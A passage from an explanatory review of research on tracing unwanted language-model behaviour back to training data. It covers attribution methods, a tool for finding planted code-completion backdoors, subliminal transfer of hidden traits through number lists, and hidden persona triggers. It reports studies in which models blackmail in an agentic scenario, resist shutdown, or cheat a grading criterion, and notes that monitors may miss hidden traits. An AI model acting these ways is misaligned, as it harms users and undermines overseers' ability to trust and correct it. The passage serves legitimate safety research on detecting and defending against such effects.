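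To rank the preference pairs, the researchers collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO but complied with afterward. For each prompt, they subtracted the model's average activation on the refusal from its average activation on the harmful answer, then averaged these differences to get a single direction. A pair scores high if the activation difference between its chosen and rejected responses points in that direction. Many of the top-ranked pairs rewarded compliance over refusal.

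They compared this ranking with LESS, a gradient-based attribution method, and with a judge that rated the toxicity of both responses. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after retraining, which was 7.6% without any intervention.

| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Labels swapped in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
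| Direction in activations | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Judge of toxicity | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Removing pairs cut harmful answers by up to 63%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses cut them by 78%. Swapping the labels of random pairs also cut them by about a third, so the ranking accounts for only part of the 78%. Swapping 30,000 labels lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark from 72.5% to between 68% and 69.4%, whichever method had chosen the pairs, but removing pairs did not lower them.

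Random removal gave rates of harmful answers between 6.7% and 8.2%, which suggests that differences of about one percentage point between methods could be due to chance. Removing the first 3,000 pairs in the judge's order still cut harmful answers by more than half, although these pairs were less than 1% of the data and the judge had no information about the trained model. Removing more pairs in the judge's order brought no further improvement, while removing more in the direction's order continued to help.

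The largest reduction, 85%, came from removing all the data from four of the 20 models that had written the responses. Xiao and Aranguri selected the models whose chosen responses appeared most often, relative to their number, among the top 3,000 pairs. They ranked the pairs with a variant that compares each pair with each of the 150 directions separately and keeps the highest similarity. Using the judge's ranking in the same test led to a 60% reduction. A column that records which model wrote each response is therefore worth keeping, since it lets a team remove a bad source without finding every bad example.

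The trained model is needed here only for the change in behaviour that defines the direction, since all the activations come from the model before DPO. Someone who already suspected the problem could write pairs of harmful answers and refusals by hand and use them to rank the data before DPO, but few people would have thought to test harmful requests with a word limit.

### Tracing one bad answer without gradients

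Sometimes a developer has only a bad output and the training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for backdoors in code completion. An attacker creates such a backdoor by planting examples in public code that teach a model to write insecure code when a certain cue appears.

CodeTracer works in three steps. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and the insecure completion and writes a structured description of the flaw, including the offending snippet. An embedding model for code then compares the snippet with every function in the training data and keeps the 500 closest files. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each of these files for the same unsafe behaviour.

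In most of the tests, 20 planted files were hidden among 80,000 others. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files across eight kinds of attack and three kinds of flaw. After the files it flagged were removed, the attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time. It also worked with eight million clean files. Attackers who knew about CodeTracer had little success when they padded their code with irrelevant functions or added misleading comments.

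Gao and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.00, but when planted files are rare, a rate that rounds to zero can still mean that most flagged files are clean. In one test, the tool flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files and about 20 planted ones, so about a third of the flagged files were part of the attack. That is good enough for cleaning a dataset but not for accusing contributors. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the three flaws are common in ordinary code, so a low false-positive rate means little unless the clean files contain similar code.

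CodeTracer examines the model's output but not the model itself. It is dataset inspection with an unusually specific question, and it works because the attacker wants the model to reproduce code much like the planted code. Gao and colleagues did not compare it with gradient-based attribution, which they rule out because providers don't normally keep gradients from training.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, trace less deliberate faults in a similar way. In one of their examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Their tool, which they applied to Tulu 3, describes prompts by attributes, such as a demand for a yes-or-no answer, and looks for attributes that accompany the unwanted behaviour in the training data. The resulting explanation includes both a trigger and a behaviour, so it is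 easy to test on new prompts.

### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

Methods that search for similar text assume that the examples behind an output resemble it, an assumption that research on fact tracing had already shown can be wrong. In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that simple word matching could rival influence methods at finding the training text that contains a fact.

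In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) distinguished passages that state a fact from passages that make the model more likely to produce it. They searched all 365 million passages on which they had pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model. For 84.5% of about 5,400 facts, BM25, a standard word-matching method, ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten. Their gradient-based method, TrackStar, did so for 51.5%.

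They then trained the finished model for one step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average increase was 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. In a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the probability less than those TrackStar chose.

Many of TrackStar's passages affected the model's guesses less directly. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. That passage may have strengthened a link between the name and Ethiopia.

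The test favours TrackStar somewhat, because the effect of one training step is close to what a gradient method calculates. Removing the passages and pretraining again would have been fairer but would have taken far too much compute. The two kinds of passage also overlapped more in larger models and later in training. Still, finding a sentence in the data is weak evidence that the model learned its answer from that sentence.

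### What the methods cost

These figures come from different datasets and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of the relative costs.

| Task | Method | Use of the fine-tuned model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 378,341 preference pairs | Direction in activations | Defines the behaviour | $30 |
| Rank the same pairs | Gradients (LESS) | Trains its own adapter on 5% of the data | $320 |
| Rank the same pairs | Language-model judge | None | $500 |
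| Score 1,000 examples | Vector Filter | None | 57 seconds |
| Score the same examples | Concept Influence | Needs its gradients | 1,170 seconds, plus the Hessian |
| Rank 25,000 SFT examples | EK-FAC | Needs its gradients | 16 GPU-hours |
| Trace one bad completion | CodeTracer | Needs only its output | $0.33 |

Rosser and Lee found that EK-FAC used the most GPU time of their methods, but that the judge cost more overall. The comparison also depends on the number of behaviours being studied. Most of the computation for EK-FAC goes into approximating the Hessian, and the result can be reused for any behaviour, while a judge normally has to be rerun on the data for each new rubric.

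Rosser and Lee spent more on retraining than on any of the scoring methods. Paulo and colleagues used 12 training runs per condition, so testing two methods and random removal to that standard takes 36 runs. For a large model, the difference between a $30 ranking and a $500 one is trivial compared with the cost of those runs.

### When to pay for attribution

Attribution can't replace inspection before training. Once the model exists, a small training run is often more useful than another set of scores. The team can fine-tune the same starting model on data that should be unrelated to the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems. If the behaviour still appears, removing examples probably won't help, whichever method chooses them. It is then more promising to look at earlier stages of training or add examples of the desired behaviour.

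If the behaviour doesn't appear, something in the rest of the data is probably responsible. The next step is to remove what a judge or a probe flags and compare the result with that of removing data at random. For visible harm in a limited part of the data, this will often be enough.

Attribution is worth using if that removal does no better than chance, if nearly every example gets the same label, as with the career advice, or if the team can't remove all the flagged examples and has to choose the worst. It is also worth using when the subject of the data is far removed from the behaviour, because Kowal and colleagues found gradients most useful in those cases.

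Unexplained side effects can also justify removing examples. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) looked for examples that mainly affected features other than the intended ones. Retraining without them improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, but the study covered only 200 examples.

Gradient similarity is a sensible method to try first, since it did nearly as well as EK-FAC in work by Paulo and colleagues. A team that plans to change its base model soon should wait until after the change to run attribution. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but correlations between different models were much lower and sometimes negative.

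## When the text does not show what the model will learn

An inspector can describe every example in a dataset correctly and still be wrong about what a model will learn from it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from Anthropic in which a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Emergent misalignment is surprising too, but someone who reads bad medical advice or insecure code in a dataset at least knows that something is wrong with the data. Side effects are harder to anticipate when every example is harmless by any reasonable description.

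### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

The clearest case is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They used a system prompt to make a GPT-4.1 model prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out any reference to owls and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* (2026). Copies trained on lists from a neutral model did so 12% of the time.

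The researchers searched the numbers for references to owls and found none. In their summary for Anthropic, they report that language models failed to detect the hidden traits reliably, with or without labelled examples in the prompt, and that reading many examples by hand didn't help either. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not have the same effect on a student based on Qwen2.5. The signal therefore seems to be a pattern specific to one base model, with no general meaning that a reader could find.

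Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same parameters, and that the teacher's have since moved by a small amount $\delta$. For an input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output with respect to its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J_x\delta$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

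$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J_x \delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is, even if it is a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different parameters, because the difference between their outputs is no longer $J_x\delta$.

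But the owl experiment does not closely match these assumptions. The student took many training steps, and it learned only from numbers sampled from the teacher, not from the teacher's output probabilities. The system prompt also changed the teacher's behaviour without changing its parameters.

### What the student picks up

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations. They measured one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

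$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_S(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$h_0$ is the original model's activations and $h_S$ is the trained student's. The system prompt $s$ either gives the model the trait or is neutral. So the first vector is the effect of the system prompt, and the second is the effect of training on the numbers.

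$v_{\text{student}}$ and $v_{\text{teacher}}$ became more alike as training went on, but for students trained on ordinary numbers, their cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. When the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of its preference for the animal. When they dropped the system prompt and added the vector instead, students did acquire the preference. Undoing the student's change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the trait, so this direction explains most of the effect but perhaps not all of it.

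This helps explain the owl result. Adding the vector changes what the model says about animals and slightly changes which numbers it tends to write. The change in numbers has no meaning and differs from model to model. A student that learns the vector to predict the numbers also changes what it says about animals.

The vector also explains why some preferences transfer and others don't. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B and found a correlation of 0.75 between how well the vector alone could change the original model's favourite and how well the student learned the preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had any effect. Testing the vector can therefore help forecast which preferences will transfer, but it requires the teacher's system prompt, and someone who has that prompt has little need to inspect the numbers.

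*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Leaving these out of the loss mostly prevents the transfer, but finding them requires a second teacher for comparison, and an inspector usually has only the text. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a vector from noisy observations, which would explain why most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples.

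### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are sceptical that the effect matters much in practice. In their experiments, it was strongest at intermediate sizes of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One set of students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in every example. These students named the wolf in 50.4% of their answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without one. Switching off the adapter at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

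The title is probably too strong. In a later study of number lists, Gemma-3-4b also acquired a trait when all its parameters were trained, although the trait faded in later epochs in most runs. And nobody outside OpenAI knows how its fine-tuning service trains the GPT models on which the original team found the effect. Blank and colleagues agree with Nief and colleagues that the preference transfers only with low-rank training. They add that it doesn't transfer with plain gradient descent and requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which is what most people use for language models.

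Strict subliminal learning is a concern for an inspector mainly when the teacher and student share a base model, training uses an adapter, and the prompts in use resemble those in training. These conditions are narrow but realistic. A team that trains specialised versions of its own model and then distils them back into one student meets the first condition by design.

### Slants too faint to see in one example

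*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* offers an account that doesn't depend on number lists. Roughly, ordinary examples are weakly correlated with many traits they don't mention. In a large mixed dataset these correlations mostly cancel, but in some subsets they point the same way, and training adds them up. Suppose each example leans towards a trait by 0.05 standard deviations. That is too small to see in a single example, but the average over 10,000 independent examples has a standard error of 0.01, so the lean is five standard errors from zero.

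This suggests measuring whole datasets, as projections onto a trait already do, instead of judging examples one at a time. It also widens the meaning of "subliminal". Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term for any large, unexpected change in a domain other than the one the data appears to teach. That definition would include most of the surprising results in this area.

Some of these slants have the same effect on different models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that fondness for Catholicism or the UK passed from a Gemma model to Qwen and OLMo models through ordinary-looking answers, even after aggressive filtering to remove any mention of the subject. The transfer is therefore very unlikely to depend on a pattern specific to Gemma's parameters.

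In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal by training it on random numbers that no teacher had written and leaving certain numbers out of the loss. The numbers that mattered varied between models, and even between runs of the same recipe with different seeds. The text was the same each time, so no description of it could have identified which numbers mattered.

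### Traits inherited from a teacher

Many developers train assistants on another model's answers, though few use lists of numbers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the finished models on the team's safety tests. The team also found that filtering the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly, even though these scores make that data an obvious place to fix problems. Filtering had similarly poor results for most of the broad habits in the Olmo 3 experiments.

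In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published experiments that replace responses instead of deleting them. They studied three unwanted traits of Gemini:

- date confusion, which means doubting that the year really is 2026 when asked to summarise a document from that year
- blackmail, in a contrived scenario where the model acts as an agent
- negative emotion, when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong

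One experiment used 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data to make four versions of the dataset. The first kept the original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three paired the same prompts with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, respectively. The pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash was then trained separately on each version.

The student showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on Gemini's responses, but largely didn't when trained on the original responses to the same prompts, so the responses made the difference. Across the three new teachers, the student's scores rose and fell with the teacher's. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, and hardly depended on which model answered them.

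Next they looked for the responses that caused the traits. A language model marked 734 prompts where the Gemini or the Olmo response mentioned a date, and 540 where one of them involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's on the date prompts removed date confusion, even though the other 93% of the data still came from Gemini. Doing the same on the role-play prompts removed blackmail. Conversely, adding Gemini's responses on just those prompts to a dataset that otherwise came from Olmo was enough to produce the trait.

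Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Someone who inspects data in order to filter it could therefore find the right examples, remove them, and still not solve the problem. A model trained without any date prompts still has to respond to them, and it apparently generalizes from the remaining responses. If Gemini wrote those, the model behaves like Gemini. Replacement, by contrast, gives the model examples of a different behaviour to learn.

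Engels and Nanda had begun with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. For date confusion and blackmail, the results bear on them as follows:

| Possible reason | After the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild versions of the trait slip past the filter and grow into stronger ones | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Weakened, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash have different initializations |
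| The data identifies the model as Gemini, and it takes on whatever pretraining taught it about Gemini | Simple versions weakened, because the three traits behave differently |
| The responses as a whole suggest an assistant that would also have the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened, because the trait changes with the responses on the same prompts |
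| Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Weakened for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Weakened, because other responses don't produce it |

For negative emotion, both explanations that involve the prompts remain possible. Pretraining seems to contribute, since an Olmo model trained on the same data scored much lower than Gemini.

The two surviving explanations are hard to tell apart. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which they take as mild evidence for an implied character. But mild versions of the trait scattered through the data would produce a similar curve. The distinction matters for inspection because a better judge could find mild versions of the trait, but an implied character may not be present in any single example.

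The blackmail result is also less clear than the date result. The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and few inspectors looking for the cause of blackmail would have thought to check role-play. But nearly every group of prompts they tried affected blackmail. Using Gemini's responses on just 89 prompts, where one of the models had refused a request, was enough to increase blackmail. Olmo is an imperfect comparison here as well, since it almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail.

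These experiments also show a weakness of attribution. If any sufficiently large part of the responses can teach a trait, removing a few responses has no effect, and an accurate influence score will be close to zero for each one. Replacing responses changes the model more than removing them and keeps the mix of prompts the same, but it requires a training run to test each guess.

### Examples that matter only in a mixture

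*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a set of examples teaches a model can depend on the rest of the dataset. The paper builds on an earlier finding that some models adopt a 19th-century persona after training on obsolete bird names.

Their dataset had 600 requests to name a bird, each beginning with the user name Michael and answered with an archaic name from Audubon's *Birds of America* of 1838. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still in use. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other user names. Gemma-3-4b reached 77.3%.

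Extra training doesn't explain the rise. In a control run with Gemma, the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but included only 100 archaic ones, and the rate was 7.7%. Adding general instruction data had no effect in this experiment. The researchers describe the judge that identified the persona as lenient, but leniency alone would have raised the rate for James and Alice as well.

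They explain the effect with a small regression model. Each archaic example has two features that might account for the old-fashioned answer: the task (naming a bird) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let $t$ and $g$ be the weights that the student gives to them. With $n_p$ archaic and $n_c$ ordinary examples, the model amounts to minimising

$$n_p\,(1 - t - g)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

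The first term is small when the two weights together explain the archaic answers. The constants $a$ and $c$ penalise movement away from the original model, and $q$ measures how closely the ordinary task matches the archaic one, from 0 to 1. A name is a small part of a prompt, so changing the answer through the name takes a larger adjustment, and $c$ is much bigger than $a$. Solving for $g$ gives

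$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

The paper uses $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With 600 archaic examples and nothing else, $t$ is about 0.90 and $g$ about 0.03. The student learns to associate the old-fashioned style almost entirely with the bird task, so the style rarely appears on the test questions, which aren't about naming birds. With 20,000 matching ordinary examples added, $t$ falls to 0.02 and $g$ rises to 0.28. The student has now been trained on thousands of bird requests with modern answers, so the task can't explain the style, and Michael is the only remaining explanation.

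These figures aren't forecasts of the persona rate, but the formula is right that ordinary data helps less as $q$ falls, and that no amount of it helps without enough archaic examples. The formula is wrong about training with no ordinary data, where it limits $g$ to at most $a/(a+c)$, or about 0.03. In an experiment with number lists, Gemma learned the trait from 50,000 trigger examples alone.

The practical danger is in testing a batch of data by itself. If a supplier's examples all use their own template, a team might fine-tune a model on the batch, find no problem, and then add the batch to a mixture in which similar tasks use another template. The supplier's template can then have the same role as Michael. Clarke and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind with harmful behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading criterion, with a system prompt that asked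 for this, and 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned. When they replaced four fifths of the examples with ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt was 15.7%.

Inspecting the whole mixture is more likely to reveal the link between the name "Michael" and archaic answers. Among the 600 archaic examples, every prompt has the name and every answer is archaic, so there is no correlation to find. In the full 20,600, the two properties occur only together, and their NPMI score is 1. A search for odd correlations could therefore find the pair if the dictionary has features for both. The inspector would then have a reason to run the usual tests with "Michael" in the prompt, although the correlation wouldn't predict a 19th-century persona.

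These results do not show that diluting bad data is generally dangerous. They come from small models and datasets built for the experiments, and in most earlier work, clean data either weakened the effect of bad data or made no difference. In one study of subliminal learning, taking a quarter of the examples from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the effect.

### What a better-informed reader could find

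However, the text may often contain clues that people miss. Ye and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but have side effects, such as making models resist shutdown. They asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was right in 86%.

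A capable model can therefore see much that a person misses. But picking the right effect from a short list is much easier than naming it unprompted, and larger models weren't reliably better at it. Many of the datasets also affected models from other families, which suggests their clues lie in the meaning of the text. Such clues don't help with data like the number lists of Wang and colleagues, where human annotators couldn't effectively identify the hidden signals either.

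A commenter on *subliminal learning across models* similarly distinguishes subtle generalization from strict subliminal learning. The commenter regards the transfer between model families as subtle generalization, and guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 could name the favoured subject more than 20% of the time with some help from the prompt. The commenter finds strict subliminal learning frightening because a monitor built on a different base model might never be able to detect it. This seems right, and is a reason to use the student's own base model as a reader wherever possible.

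Several methods from the autumn of 2026 use a model in this way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, which recovers prompts that can reveal a subliminal effect before anyone trains a student. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses pretrained models to recognise the hidden instruction behind a text. This method needs a list of candidate instructions, and its accuracy depends on how well they match the real one. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out a similar limitation in methods for preventing the transfer, which generally require knowing the trait.

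Attribution ought to do better here, since it doesn't depend on what the text means. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested EK-FAC and two versions of gradient similarity on three models. The methods found the responsible data in some settings, but they could not reliably filter out subliminal learning. Removing single tokens worked better than removing whole examples, whichever method was used to select them.

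The most encouraging result is from November 2026. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, presents GradDiff, a gradient-based method that identified a trait hidden in a test dataset without any information about what to look for. An inspector would want such a tool for data that reads as harmless. However, this was a controlled test with a trait the researchers already knew, and a real dataset may contain many slight biases or none.

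### Recording where the data came from

The other reply is that the inspector can examine the source as well as the text. "Subliminal Learning" recommends this, and argues that safety evaluations may have to cover the origins of models and training data, and the processes that created them. A record could list the model that wrote each response, that model's base model and system prompt, and any later filtering. An inspector could then see that teacher and student share a base model, which nobody could tell from a list of numbers.

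Knowing which model was the teacher also makes it easier to predict some of the student's behaviour. In the experiments at Google DeepMind, the student's date confusion and blackmail rose and fell with the teacher's, so running the behaviour tests on the teacher before using its responses would have given warning of both. The tests would not have shown how much of each to expect, because teachers were consistently more confused about dates than their students, while students blackmailed more than their teachers. Testing the teacher would also have been little use for predicting negative emotion.

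If nobody recorded which model wrote the responses, a classifier like the ones Mansour and Heckel trained could check a supplier's data for responses from an unexpected teacher. An inspector who finds a bad source can remove all its responses, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2's preference data, but the experiments with Gemini suggest replacing them with a better teacher's responses to the same prompts.

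Provenance records can also miss problems. No teacher model generated Long and Paulo's numbers, so only a record of the training procedure would show that anything was unusual. The archaic and modern bird names came from the same book, so a record of their source would not distinguish them. A record is also useful only if someone knows, or can test, what is wrong with the source.

The records should also stay out of the training text. If every prompt contains a tag that names the teacher, a student can learn to treat that tag as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such tags and templates before mixing data from different sources, but haven't yet tested whether this works.
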